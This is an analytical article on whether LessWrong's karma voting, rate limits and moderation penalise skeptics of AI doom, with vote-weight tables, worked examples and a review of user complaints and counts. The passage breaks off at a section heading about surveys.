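# Is LessWrong voting biased against skeptics of AI doom? The complaints and the data

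## How does voting on LessWrong work, and what would count as bias?

LessWrong is a public forum about human reasoning and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on both subjects, founded it in 2009. It hosts much of the argument over "AI doom", an informal name for the view that advanced AI is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity. Readers vote on posts and comments, and the votes largely determine what other readers see. Some users say that posts by people who doubt AI doom lose points for their conclusions rather than their arguments.

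The original site had fallen quiet by 2017, when a new team took it over and rebuilt it. That team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley nonprofit that is not neutral about AI doom, since its stated purpose includes reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity's future. It also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety researchers whose posts appear automatically on LessWrong. In 2025 it built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and worked on the launch of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, Lightcone wrote that the number of visitors had almost doubled in a year, and that ideas from the site had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Fundraising appeals may exaggerate, but this one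 also cites a 2023 survey by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, of about 350 people whose work on catastrophic risks the funder thought promising. Around 40 of them put LessWrong, not counting Yudkowsky's own writing, among the four things that had influenced them most. It seems likely, then, that an unusually large share of the people who read a post doubting AI doom on LessWrong disagree with it, though this doesn't show how they vote.

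### Karma, vote by vote

Each post and comment has a karma score, the net weighted total of the votes on it. Each author has a karma total, the sum of the scores on everything that author has written. In its guidance, LessWrong asks readers to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. It does not ask them to vote on whether a post is true.

A reader can cast a normal vote with a click or a strong vote by holding the button down. How many points the vote moves depends on the voter's own karma. LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, a help page that the site's developers last edited in April 2024, gives the full scale, from which these are selected steps:

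| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Strong votes grow slowly with karma: going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds three points. Normal votes are worth at most two points. A voter's influence therefore depends heavily on how often they hold the button down to cast a strong vote. Someone with 1,000 karma who always votes strongly moves scores three times as far with each vote as someone with 25,000 karma who never does.

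Little public information exists on how often people use strong votes. In the discussion under LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, one user reviewed six weeks of his own voting history and found that he had voted strongly on perhaps one or two comments in a hundred and had given strong upvotes to somewhere between 5% and 25% of posts. He added that he often votes strongly during community controversies. If others do the same, strong votes will cluster on the posts where opinion is most divided, though one person's habits are weak evidence for that. The same user recalled that the site weights votes partly to stop waves of newcomers from overwhelming its culture.

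LessWrong automatically adds an author's own vote to anything they publish, with a strong upvote for a post and a normal upvote for a comment. A first-time author's post therefore starts at 1 point, while a post by someone with 25,000 karma starts at 10.

A few heavy votes can outweigh many light ones. For example, an author with 120 karma publishes a post, which opens at a score of 3. Twenty readers, each with less than 1,000 karma, give it a normal upvote, raising the score to 23. Then three established users cast strong downvotes. Two of them have 25,000 karma and take off 10 points each, and the third has 10,000 and takes off 9. The post now stands at −6, although twenty of its twenty-three voters upvoted it. Had the three used normal downvotes, the score would be 17. Had they cast strong upvotes, it would be 52. Upvotes and downvotes carry the same weight, so established users can raise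 a skeptical post's score as much as they can lower it.

A post's score affects how many people see it. The default list on the front page ranks posts by karma discounted for age, using a formula that LessWrong took from the technology site Hacker News. A post that gains points in its first hours stays near the top, where more people read it and vote on it. In 2025 the team also added a feed that selects older and newer material for each reader.

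Moderators also affect how many people see a post. They sort posts into "Frontpage" posts, which everyone sees by default, and "personal" posts, which readers must choose to display. Frontpage posts should have lasting relevance and aim to explain rather than persuade, so polemics and posts about the community tend not to qualify. A combative critique of the AI safety field could therefore score low just because few people saw it. Moderators also pick about three posts a week to email to subscribers, who numbered over 30,000 in January 2025.

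### Agreement votes

Since 2022, readers have been able to vote on whether they agree with a comment separately from voting on its karma. Agreement votes are weighted by voter, as karma votes are, but they don't affect the comment's karma, its author's karma or the comment's visibility. The team hoped that this would lead readers to give karma to good comments they thought were mistaken. Comments with high karma and negative agreement show that this sometimes happens.

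Posts have no agreement votes. One obstacle is that a post usually makes many claims. When users discussed letting authors choose one claim for readers to vote on, one user objected that the results would be misleading. Someone who wrote a long argument for doom might choose the claim that the risk of extinction is at least 50%, and everyone who accepted that figure would then appear to endorse the whole argument. A commenter on *The Perils of Popularity*, an essay critical of LessWrong's voting, favored adding agreement votes to posts so that people could show disagreement without also voting on whether the post belongs on the front page.

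Bias is harder to study because a skeptical post has only one score, which a downvote lowers in the same way whether the reader found the post badly argued or merely disagreed with it.

Even on comments, karma and agreement are probably not fully separate. One user, commenting on the site's rate limits, complained that an unfamiliar but correct claim attracts disagreement votes first and karma downvotes afterwards. Another objected when the team introduced the separate agreement vote, because he thought agreement *should* affect ranking. He had been voting based on how glad he was that a comment had been written, multiplied by how much he agreed with it. That is a defensible way to vote, and the guidance doesn't forbid it.

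### Automatic rate limits

Low scores can also limit how often a person may write. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, a post by Raemon, the moderator who designed the system, explains these limits and lists the thresholds as of January 25, 2025. Most of the limits depend on "recent karma", the net score of a user's last 20 posts and comments, excluding the user's own upvotes. Many also require a minimum number of different downvoters, so that one reader cannot trigger them alone.

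| Condition | Minimum downvoters | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | none | 3 comments a day, 2 posts a week |
| Total karma −1 or lower | none | 1 comment a day, 1 post per two weeks |
| Recent karma 1 or lower (users under 2,000 total karma) | none | 3 comments a day |
| Recent karma −1 | 3 | 1 comment an hour |
| Recent karma −5 | 4 | 1 comment a day |
| Recent karma −15 | 4 | 1 post a week; 1 comment per three days if total karma is 500 or less |
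| Recent karma −30, total karma −1 or lower | 5 | 1 post per two weeks |
| Recent karma −60, total karma −1 or lower | 5 | 1 post per four weeks |
| Latest post at −15 | 4 | 1 post a week |

A user is also limited to one post every three weeks if their recent karma is −45, or if a single post of theirs is at −45 with five downvoters. A user with negative total karma whose items from the past month sum to −30 is limited to one comment a week.

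In a note added to the post, Raemon wrote that the escalating limits now apply only to users whose total karma is negative, because the team had no measure of downvoting good enough to avoid limiting people it wanted to keep. The list still includes the older thresholds beside that note. About a year after the January 2025 update, a user who had just hit a limit found the rule responsible on the site's moderation page. It allowed three comments a day unless the user's last 20 posts and comments had a net karma of at least 2. This matches the third row of the table, so at least that cap appears to have stayed in force.

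Users can easily hit this cap. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* notes that most comments get no votes, and someone whose last 20 comments got none has recent karma of zero, which is low enough to trigger the cap. A user with 600 karma whose last 20 items add up to +8 would also hit it after one strong downvote worth 10 points, which brings the sum to −2.

Some automatic limits require a minimum number of downvoters, but this protects people less than it seems to. Raemon conceded in the comments that prolific writers collect several downvoters across 20 items even when readers mostly like their work, and a single strong vote can then trigger the limit. Moderators thought at the time that the automatic limits affected very few people. The limits matter to the question of bias mainly because someone allowed to post only once a fortnight leaves fewer posts to count.

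### Why a low positive score can be bad news

LessWrong scores lean strongly positive, so zero is a poor dividing line between posts that readers liked and posts they disliked. During a dispute over how to treat one long-standing user, a senior moderator said that comments at +70 are common and comments at −70 very rare. He explained that well-scored items are more visible and so collect more votes, and that most people feel pushing someone below zero is much harsher than leaving them close to it. Raemon also found that users hesitate to downvote.

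The only recent averages the site's operators have given come from Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising appeal. In November 2025 the site carried 748 posts. Participants in Inkhaven, a residency where writers publish something every day for a month, wrote 212 of them, and those posts averaged 50 karma. The rest averaged 27.8, which puts the overall mean at about 34. The typical post probably scored lower, since a few very popular posts pull the mean upward. The moderator quoted above complained that karma is noisy because a link from a popular Twitter account can bring an ordinary post hundreds of points. Still, a post that ends on 8 has done poorly by comparison. If its author has 5,000 karma, all 8 points may come from the automatic self-vote.

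Readers who disapprove of a skeptical post can disadvantage it without downvoting, by withholding an upvote they would have given a similar post on the other side. Counting only skeptical posts with negative scores would miss nearly all of this, so it is more useful to compare skeptical posts' scores with what similar posts usually get. The number of votes, which LessWrong shows alongside the score, also helps. A post with 8 points went largely unnoticed if it got three votes, but split its readers if it got sixty.

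### Three claims inside the word "bias"

People who say that LessWrong voting is biased against skeptics may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. A skeptical post here means one that argues that AI doom is unlikely or that a central assumption of the safety field is wrong.

The weakest claim is that skeptical posts score lower on average, a difference we can call the raw gap. This gap could exist even if every voter were fair. For example, skeptics' posts may be worse, or skeptics may more often be newcomers, whose posts start at 1 point instead of 10 and who have no following on the site.

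A stronger claim is that a skeptical post scores lower because of its stance than an equally good post by the same author that takes the other side. Most people who complain seem to have this stance penalty in mind. It would appear in the data as a difference in score between skeptical and non-skeptical posts matched on quality and the author's standing. Quality has to be judged by something other than the votes, or the comparison is circular. A stance penalty would not prove bad faith, because readers who believe a conclusion is false and sincerely want to see fewer posts with it are following the guidance when they downvote those posts.

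Another claim is that voters forgive sloppy posts that support the common view and punish sloppy posts that oppose it, but treat good posts on either side well. If so, the gap in votes between the two sides would be wide among weak posts and would narrow, vanish or even reverse among strong ones.

Raemon, a moderator, described something close to this last pattern in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*. In Raemon's account, low-quality posts and comments usually end up somewhat upvoted if they fit the consensus and somewhat downvoted if they are contrarian. High-quality ones do well if they fit the consensus and usually do very well if they are contrarian. This was an impression from watching votes, with no counts to support it. Raemon accepted that people sometimes downvote merely because they disagree, but thought this was rarely the main cause, and called it a fair question whether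 weak consensus posts deserve their upvotes.

Some invented scores in the shape of that grid show how far apart the three claims can come:

| | Weak post | Strong post |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 10 | 40 |
| Skeptical | −5 | 55 |

Suppose half the posts on each side are weak. Both sides then average 25, so a simple comparison of averages shows no bias, even though a weak skeptical post scores 15 points below a weak consensus post. Now suppose 80% of the skeptical posts are weak, while the consensus side stays at half. The skeptical average drops to 7, and the raw gap becomes 18 points. Nine of those points come from the difference in quality, because the consensus average would fall from 25 to 16 if 80% of consensus posts were weak. The other 9 points are the average stance penalty on the skeptical posts people wrote.

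A regression, which estimates how several factors jointly predict a score, can separate these parts. Let S be 1 for a skeptical post and 0 for a consensus post, let Q be 1 for a strong post and 0 for a weak one, and hold the author's standing fixed. Then:

score = a + b·S + c·Q + d·(S × Q) + chance variation

In the invented table, a is 10, b is −15, c is 30 and d is 30. The effect of skepticism on a weak post is b, a loss of 15 points. For a strong post the effect is b + d, a gain of 15. If d were zero and b negative, skeptics would lose the same number of points at every level of quality. If b and d were both zero, any raw gap would have to come from who writes skeptical posts and how well they write them. A regression without the S × Q term gives only a single average effect. In the evenly split case that average would be zero, even though weak skeptical posts lose 15 points and strong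 ones gain 15.

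## What do users complain about, and how do moderators reply?

Users complained as early as 2012 that LessWrong voters punish weak skeptical arguments and forgive weak arguments for popular views. Others have since complained that voters don't explain their downvotes, that readers have no other way to show disagreement with a post, and that moderators restrict people for their views. Moderators have replied to all of these complaints and conceded a fair amount.

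### A double standard for weak arguments

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on LessWrong. Readers upvoted the critique heavily, and defenders of the site still cite it as evidence that dissent is welcome. A commenter called srdiamond drew the opposite conclusion. Other users had made the same criticisms earlier, srdiamond wrote, but they lacked Karnofsky's standing, and their posts stayed in a less prominent part of the site where readers almost ignored them. The commenter added that readers noticed dissent only when a frustrated dissenter broke the site's norms, and then they voted it down.

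Srdiamond's main example was a political comment that the editors had not promoted to the main section, although it had 37 points and, supposedly, almost 800 responses. A user called Rain pointed out that the comment had only 32 replies, and that editors could promote posts but not comments. The other responses were to the post above it. Srdiamond admitted the error, but asked whether Rain would have been so harsh about a factual mistake by someone on Rain's own side. Srdiamond said that bias works more through double standards than through outright discrimination.

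Another commenter made the charge more carefully, saying that LessWrong readers generally gave credit to good arguments on either side, but downvoted bad arguments they disagreed with and upvoted equally bad ones they agreed with. As a result, the commenter argued, people who dissented often without polishing every comment would collect downvotes and eventually give up. The commenter had tried to compensate by upvoting several of srdiamond's comments and downvoting some of Rain's. The commenter's own earlier remark stood at −3. Someone else replied that such a score meant annoying less than 0.1% of LessWrong's users, and the commenter answered that the default settings hid anything at −2 or below.

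One user often criticized popular views on the site, including the view that an "intelligence explosion" of self-improving AI was likely, and usually got upvotes for it. In the user's experience, people who blamed downvotes on their unpopular opinions had more often argued badly or been rude. But the user had also seen an exchange that came close to a controlled comparison. Two comments in it were about equally good and equally rude, yet scored +10 and −7. Because they were in the same conversation, differences in visibility probably don't explain the 17-point gap. However, the user had picked the pair because it was striking, and thought such cases were not at all common.

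About eleven years later, the moderator Raemon, whose real name is Raymond Arnold, gave much the same description as the 2012 commenter. In *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, he imagined a user objecting that people were downvoting them just for disagreeing with the consensus. Arnold replied that if this happened a lot he would be quite worried, and not just about the rate limits but about LessWrong as a whole. His impression was that quality and tone also mattered, as his full grid shows:

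| | Low quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Somewhat upvoted, or heavily if funny or emotionally resonant | Pretty upvoted |
| Contrarian | Somewhat downvoted, or heavily if rude | Heavily upvoted |

The first column of the grid shows a double standard for weak posts. Arnold was open about this, but he denied that contrarians face a general penalty and said that some contrarian posts of medium quality get modest upvotes. He did not say how consensus posts of medium quality do, so the grid doesn't show whether skeptics lose points at that level, where many posts presumably fall.

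Arnold also defended the downvotes themselves as basically right. Judging by the votes he had seen, he thought people who complain about downvotes tend to argue poorly or repeat old discussions without adding anything, often ignoring the standard rebuttals.

This is reasonable, but the burden is probably heavier on one side. Someone who argues on LessWrong that AI doom is unlikely must answer a large body of writing that regular readers know well, while someone who argues that it is likely can rely on that writing without restating it. Readers who already agree with a post are also less likely to notice which objections it leaves out. Two authors could therefore do equal work, and readers could still sincerely judge one post to be better. Whether this is bias depends partly on whether a good post must, by definition, engage with earlier writing on LessWrong.

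Arnold linked to Yudkowsky's essay *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* as background on how the site approaches moderation. In it, Yudkowsky told readers to trust themselves when they want to downvote a comment that seems low-quality but worry that they merely disagree with it or dislike its author. He was concerned that online communities decay when good members are too scrupulous to defend them. That may be true, but hesitating before a downvote is also one of the few checks on readers who mistake disagreement for low quality.

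### Nathan Young's post and the thread that followed

The fullest recent argument on the subject began on September 5, 2025, when Nathan Young, a frequent contributor, explained in *My AI Vibes are Shifting* why he had become less worried about AI. He put his probability of doom at perhaps 1%, down from 5% a couple of years before, but still thought AI was probably a very serious issue. He warned that he had written the post in about 30 minutes and might be very wrong. In his view, five of his eleven considerations reduced the risk, including the spread of AI revenue across many companies, which he thought made it easier for governments to stay in control. Three increased it, such as the chance of conflict between the United States and China, and he was unsure about the other three.

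The post showed 6 points on its first day, most or all of which may have come from Young's automatic upvote of his own post. He later noted that it had four votes and neutral karma overall, and hoped that people had downvoted it because they found it not worth reading rather than because they disagreed with it.

One reader who had downvoted Young's post explained why, which rarely happens. The reader thought Young had left out the most important question, which is how hard it is to align AI (make it reliably pursue the goals people intend). If alignment is very hard, the reader argued, the items on Young's list hardly matter. The reader also objected to publishing a probability of doom based on "vibes", and said they would have upvoted the same observations without the number and under a more modest title. Young answered that his title was hardly confident. If readers downvote everyone who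 sets out clear considerations but misses a very high standard, he wrote, they will "tax disagreement". The reader reread the post, saw that Young had marked the number as a vibe and disclaimed strong predictions, and removed the downvote.

Another reader upvoted the post despite disagreeing with most of its reasoning. It seemed fairly clear to them that the post was downvoted mainly for going against community opinion. They wrote that LessWrong had never consistently demanded fully worked-out arguments, and that most people would have encouraged a well-known forecaster who announced a batch of half-formed arguments.

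Both readers may be right, since different people cast the votes. The downvoter said they had never downvoted a post for its stance if it tried to deal with the difficulty of alignment, and that they also did not downvote posts that covered only part of the question and gave no probability of doom. Applied fairly, that rule would also penalize a 30-minute post that raised the author's estimate from 5% to 20% without discussing alignment. The exchange doesn't show whether readers would have downvoted such a post too.

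Young then raised the matter more generally in *Nathan Young's Shortform*, a page for his brief notes. By this time the post stood at −1 without his vote. He called this "sort of fine", as he didn't think it was a great article, but he thought a community that wants people to think about AI might not want to penalize those who do. He compared it to his time as a Christian, when questions were always acceptable in principle, but asking why the Bible was true would have got him a stern look and a one-paragraph answer.

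In the discussion, one participant asked what would happen to a genuine critic who did what the site asks and set out a transparent list of considerations. If readers reward only the criticism that convinces them, the participant suggested, the site will probably remain an echo chamber. Another commenter went further. More than one excellent critic of AI pessimism, this commenter said, had cut back on writing for LessWrong because it was grueling and unrewarding. The commenter expected the site to keep sliding toward AI doom and away from its original subject, rationality, and gave four reasons:

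- LessWrong has lower standards for arguments that support AI doom than for arguments against it.
- It demands less politeness from prominent believers in doom.
- Network effects push it in the same direction.
- It continues to give prominence to doom material, such as MIRI's book.

Only the first complaint is directly about how readers judge posts, and the commenter gave no scores or paired examples to support it. The complaint about the book concerns what the site's operators promote, and the one about politeness could concern either moderators or voters. A study that found no voting penalty for a post's stance would therefore leave much of this commenter's case unanswered.

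A member of the site team largely accepted the prediction, writing that the default direction was toward "evaporative cooling", in which people who disagree with a group leave and the remaining members become more uniform. The team member said the team probably needed to do something more deliberate about it. The team already favored new authors and contributors with new perspectives when choosing posts to feature, but it did not do a huge amount beyond that. The team member asked for suggestions, and also asked to be told privately which critics had cut back, to judge how large the loss was.

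The commenter said the team tries hard and does better than most teams would, but worried that once a site becomes known as the place to discuss doom, it will attract people who want to discuss doom, whatever its moderators intend. This change in the mix of readers could produce a raw gap in scores even if no reader's standards changed.

### Should posts have agreement votes?

The same thread contains the clearest public argument over agreement votes on posts. The team had run a voting trial in *Open Thread—Jan 2022 [Vote Experiment!]* (2022), and on June 24, 2022 it announced agreement votes for all new comment threads. The announcement has 151 points, so readers seem to have welcomed the change. Three years later, a commenter in Young's thread asked whether the team had tried agreement votes on posts. The commenter said that people were predictably downvoting posts they disagreed with,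 and that a separate vote seemed like an obvious fix that users had requested many times.

The team member was not very confident about refusing, but thought that agreement votes on posts would be "pretty bad". Even on comments, such votes encourage readers to reduce everything to one statement that is either true or false. This usually works for short comments, but the team member thought it basically never works for posts. The team could let readers react anonymously to particular passages, but that would further complicate an already very complicated reaction system.

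A commenter replied that people already tend to reduce their feelings about a post to "yay" or "boo" and then feel a strong urge to announce the result, which they do on LessWrong with karma. An agreement vote would give them another way to announce it. The commenter admitted that the tally might be "kinda dumb and meaningless", but thought it would be worth having if it stopped readers from driving people with minority opinions into negative karma and off the site. Another participant similarly argued that a single karma score already compresses a reader's opinion of a post even more than two scores would.

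Young's page contains an earlier example of the problem, on a subject far from AI. Young had complained that, of his two recent articles, the one he considered much closer to reality got much less karma. A commenter replied that the more successful article, about dealing with journalists, was easy to read and appealed to many LessWrong users' dislike of journalists. The commenter added that posts like that get lots of upvotes and push others off the front page, and saw this as one argument for a separate approval vote on posts. Another reader attributed the gap to quality, saying that the journalism article was much better and that they had given up on the other because its usefulness wasn't clear.

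The commenters make the stronger case, at least for a trial of agreement votes on posts. As the team objected, an agreement score on a post would be hard to interpret, but it might still draw disagreement away from karma, which is what the commenters wanted it for. One participant pointed out that the EA Forum, a sister site for people interested in effective altruism, already has agreement votes on posts, but didn't know what effect they had.

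Still, agreement votes would probably not remove every penalty for a comment's stance. In a separate discussion, a LessWrong administrator described karma as a measure of how much attention a reader wants something to get. The administrator might upvote a comment that seemed wrong but was valuable to read, or downvote a correct one that was unhelpful, but wrong comments generally had to offer more to be worth people's time. A user worried that downvoting whatever seems obviously wrong could turn the site into a circle of mutual approval.

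If most voters think AI doom is likely and all of them vote as the administrator does, skeptical posts will have to be better to earn the same karma, even though nobody is using karma just to express disagreement. A skeptical post might still do well if readers learned enough from it. An agreement vote would give voters another way to express reflexive disapproval, but it would not change their considered view that a mistaken post deserves less attention.

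### Downvotes without reasons

Another common complaint is that readers downvote posts without saying why. On September 12, a week after Young's post, a user published *Visionary arrogance and a criticism of LessWrong voting* (2025), which is about contrarian writing in general, not AI doom. The user wrote that contrarians may spend hours on a post, receive only a couple of downvotes, and learn nothing, while the site shows the post to fewer people. The user accepted Arnold's grid and argued that if strong contrarian posts are so valuable, LessWrong should help contrarians improve their weak ones. The user proposed requiring anyone who downvotes a post to choose a reaction or write at least 30 characters of explanation.

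The author predicted that readers would downvote the post without useful feedback, and said that upvotes would change the author's mind. By the next day the post had a score of −15 from ten votes, and it then fell to −17 from twelve. The author took this as support for the criticism, though a badly written post would have produced the same result. One reader left detailed feedback, saying that the post was confusing, shifted in tone and referred to its recommendation before explaining it. The author agreed about the recommendation and moved it to the top. Another reader linked to a similar discussion from several months earlier. The author took the link as an explanation for a downvote, called the reasoning flawed and downvoted the comment, but reversed that vote after the reader clarified. The author's reply to this reader fell to −7.

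The post's score later recovered to −3, either because votes after the first day were more favorable on balance or because some early voters changed their votes. People who complain in the first hours may therefore report a much lower score than the post eventually gets.

The site team opposes requiring voters to give reasons. In Young's thread, a commenter proposed making voters mark the passage they were voting on and letting them add a reason that only the author could see. A team member replied that people already downvote too little, and that requiring explanations only for downvotes would make this worse. Requiring them for upvotes too, the team member said, would make voting more than ten times as much work and basically remove it as a signal. The commenter guessed that people avoid downvoting because it feels rude, especially toward someone new, while a signed critical comment takes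 a lot of effort. If so, authors will continue to get unexplained downvotes from readers with useful criticism.

A similar complaint came from a new user who was, if anything, more pessimistic than the typical LessWrong reader. The user had argued that capitalist competition makes human extinction from AI inevitable, because anyone who slows down to make AI safe will lose to someone who doesn't. Readers downvoted the user's essays, mostly without commenting, and the user announced that they were leaving. One commenter thought the thesis was pretty mainstream on LessWrong and strongly suspected that Yudkowsky believed it. The commenter guessed that readers had downvoted the essay because they saw it as a political argument with no practical use, since nobody is in a position to abolish capitalism. The commenter considered the reaction unjustified, but had not read the essay because they expected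 to agree with it.

The author disagreed that the idea was mainstream. The author wrote that others thought capitalism makes alignment harder, while the essay was meant to show that it makes alignment impossible. When another user pointed to a well-known 2014 essay on destructive competition by the blogger Scott Alexander, the author replied that Alexander never reached that conclusion about AI. The author also thought that only accepted members of the community could count on people reading their work.

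These downvotes can't have been a penalty for doubting AI doom, since the author was predicting it. Yet the author's complaint closely resembles those of skeptics. It describes unexplained downvotes, readers who dismiss what they haven't read, and a community that listens only to its own members. Writing about politics as an unknown author may be enough to get this reception.

A complaint can record a score on a given day, and when a downvoter replies, as one did to Young, it can reveal that person's reason. Several complaints from unconnected people also suggest what a researcher should look for. But complaints don't show how common the problem is, because skeptics whose posts did well have little reason to complain, and some of the people who complain are not skeptics. Most complaints also lack the most important comparison, which is how the same readers would have voted on an equally good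 post arguing the other side.

### Do moderators hold skeptics to a different standard?

Some users accuse the moderators as well as the voters. In a 2023 thread about restrictions on commenting, one user asked what people expected when they walked into an "echo chamber of doom" and complained of censorship. The user compared this to arguing with Mormon bishops that their founder was a fraud. The user added that believers in doom tell critics they would get fewer downvotes if they worded their disagreement too vaguely for anyone to understand.

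The same user wondered whether believers in AI doom were morons, and assumed they feared malevolent AI. Another commenter corrected the user, saying that most believers worry AI will be indifferent to people and harm them while pursuing its own goals. Readers could have downvoted the user for the insult or the error rather than for skepticism, and the score would have looked the same.

A more self-critical user, who had a background in machine learning and had moved partway toward Yudkowsky's views, admitted to possibly contributing to the downvotes on bad arguments. This user did not think anyone had designed LessWrong as an echo chamber, and noted that the site's explicit aim is to welcome people who disagree and can explain why, step by step. But the user said that when many people with similar opinions vote, they unintentionally create some pressure toward uniformity. One symptom, according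 to the user, was that newcomers had too few guides to writing claims that LessWrong readers would upvote even while disagreeing with them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, addressed the charge against moderators in 2024, in reply to a user who had reviewed a list of rate-limited accounts. Habryka wrote that in every moderation decision, he asks himself whether he is tempted to decide a certain way because the person disagrees with him. He felt that, as a result, he needed substantially stronger grounds to limit or ban people who disagreed with him than people who agreed. He was comfortable judging how people reason, because he saw it as his job to protect the site's shared approach to reasoning, but he did not think he had a mandate to enforce his own conclusions. He asked users to complain if they saw moderators restrict someone for an opinion reached by sane methods.

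In Young's thread, a member of the team similarly said that they tried hard to moderate criticism of AI risk more leniently. They thought that most of the team did too, but could not tell whether they were correcting for their bias too much or too little. They asked for examples of biased moderation and noted that moderation is only a small part of what shapes the site's culture.

These statements are probably sincere, and they count against the idea that the team sets out to silence skeptics. But they are moderators' descriptions of their own conduct, and neither included figures. It is also hard to judge reasoning separately from conclusions. A moderator who has spent years on the arguments for AI doom may honestly see a failure to address them as bad reasoning, much as Arnold did when he faulted complainers for ignoring the standard rebuttals.

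Habryka's standard also applies only once a case reaches him. At the time of his statement, the team was testing a rule that flagged users for review after roughly five downvotes from people with more than 1,000 karma, on comments whose scores were already negative. Moderators reviewed the cases by hand and imposed a limit in 60% of them. One moderator who worked on this said the rule did not have "an amazing track record so far". If established users downvote skeptics partly for their stance, such a rule will flag too many skeptics. A lenient moderator can decline to limit them, but that does not restore the karma they lost.

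## What do users' own counts show?

In April 2024 Gerald Monroe, a user whom moderators had restricted three times, reviewed the other accounts then under rate limits. He expected to find that their views on AI explained the limits, because he thought the site's owners firmly believed in AI doom.

Monroe skimmed each user's comments, noted any view of AI he found, and looked for heavily downvoted items. He skipped several users with negative total karma because he thought the reason for their limits was obvious. His notes cover 15 other accounts. Sorted by AI view and by the apparent reason for the limit, they come out like this:

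| AI view Monroe noted | One heavily downvoted comment | Poorly received overall | No clear reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes in doom | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Interested in safety methods, no view on doom noted | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Disputes a common view on the site | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| None noted | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 5 | 15 |

Monroe gave the average karma per comment for five of these accounts. One averaged −2 and the others 1.02, 2.23, 2.49 and 2.52. The lowest and highest averages both belonged to believers in doom. In 2023, a moderator had told Monroe that his record of nearly 1,000 karma from nearly 900 comments was not a great sign. Three of the five accounts averaged about twice Monroe's rate when the team limited them, which is partly why he found the limits so hard to explain.

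Monroe concluded that AI views did not explain the limits, since many of the limited users were on the doom side. He still remarked that some of the most intelligent people on the list held mainstream views on AI rather than those common among effective altruists, but his notes don't really support this. They clearly describe only one user as limited over an opinion about AI that he found reasonable, which was that enhancing human intelligence would raise the same control problems as AI and more.

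Monroe published a result he hadn't expected, which counts in his favor. But he recorded no AI view for eight of the 15 accounts, and readers had downvoted those eight the most. If voters do punish skeptics, the effect would be easiest to see in those accounts.

Monroe also had to guess why users had been limited, and commenters supplied some reasons he had missed. One limited user blamed a bad April Fools' joke and didn't contest the limit. Another commenter said one account had posted what looked like advertisements and had presumably deleted them after they were downvoted. That would explain why Monroe couldn't account for the user's negative karma.

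*LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, a 2023 announcement that the review links to, lists it at 62 points, although one commenter had expected the review's score to go negative.

### How users got onto the list

Many of these limits came from the experimental rule that flagged people downvoted by users with more than 1,000 karma. Moderators then limited 60% of those flagged. Users who hit an automatic limit see an explanation when they try to comment. Those limited by hand probably did not see one, and one moderator conceded that the team should perhaps have built a way to tell them.

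Bias could enter at either stage. Senior users might downvote skeptics too readily, or moderators might be quicker to limit a flagged skeptic than a flagged believer. Monroe's list doesn't separate the two, but the team could, because it knows which users the rule flagged and which of those the moderators did not limit.

Suppose this rule flagged all 16 limited users, counting Monroe. If moderators limited 60% of the people it flagged, it must have flagged about 27, and moderators left 11 of them without limits. Now suppose that 10 of the 27 were skeptics and that moderators limited six of those. They would have limited 60% of the flagged skeptics and 59% of the others (10 of 17), so their decisions would show no sign of bias. Skeptics would still make up 37% of the flagged users. Whether that is too many depends on what share of commenters were skeptics.

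The team has not published the views of the users it decided not to limit. Habryka said he felt good about limiting everyone on Monroe's list, and that he thought the decisions reflected his higher standard for limiting people who disagree with him. The list contains only people he decided to limit, so it can't support either that claim or a charge of bias.

Explaining the moderators' criteria, Habryka named several habits that make someone a poor fit for LessWrong, among them arguing from authority and disliking to speak in probabilities. These habits concern how people argue, and people on any side can have them. But a skeptical newcomer might naturally write "most machine learning researchers don't believe this," which is an argument from authority. In April 2023 a moderator told Monroe that "may not" is not a sufficient argument and that he needed to give probabilities. Monroe had criticized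 a post about an article in *Time*, probably Yudkowsky's call to shut down advanced AI development, and he says he did give probabilities. The moderator's request is fair enough, but to test whether moderators are even-handed, one would have to check whether they ask the same of people who write that AI "may" kill everyone.

Downvotes can also come from a grudge. In a separate case, an established user downvoted around 40 of another person's posts and comments within an hour or two, with a median of eight seconds between votes. Moderators warned the user and reversed the votes. The voting was easy to detect because it was so fast, and someone who took a few minutes over each vote would have been much harder to catch.

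### The missing comparison group

A list of punished users can't show bias by itself, however carefully someone codes it, because it leaves out everyone who behaved similarly and went unpunished. Suppose that six of 16 limited users are skeptics, and that the site has 400 users who comment about as often and on similar subjects. The six could mean very different things:

| Skeptics among the 400 | Share of skeptics limited | Share of others limited |
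|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 of 60 (10%) | 10 of 340 (2.9%) |
| 150 | 6 of 150 (4%) | 10 of 250 (4%) |

In the first case, a skeptic is more than three times as likely as anyone else to end up with a limit. In the second, skeptics and everyone else face the same risk. The list of 16 is identical in both cases.

Monroe's inference in the other direction fails for the same reason. If believers in doom greatly outnumber skeptics among active commenters, a biased process would still limit many believers. Finding several believers among the limited users therefore rules out only the claim that moderators limit nobody but skeptics, which few people would defend.

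The numbers are also small enough that one label can change the result. If limits fell at random on 400 users of whom 60 were skeptics, six or more of the 16 limited users would be skeptics only about 2% of the time, which would be decent evidence of a pattern if the labels were right. If a second reader decides that one of the six isn't really a skeptic, the figure rises to about 7%. Monroe's notes have eight blanks, so readers should expect at least one disputed label. Even a solid difference in the risk of being limited wouldn't show whether the limited skeptics wrote worse comments.

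### Can the surveys supply a base rate?

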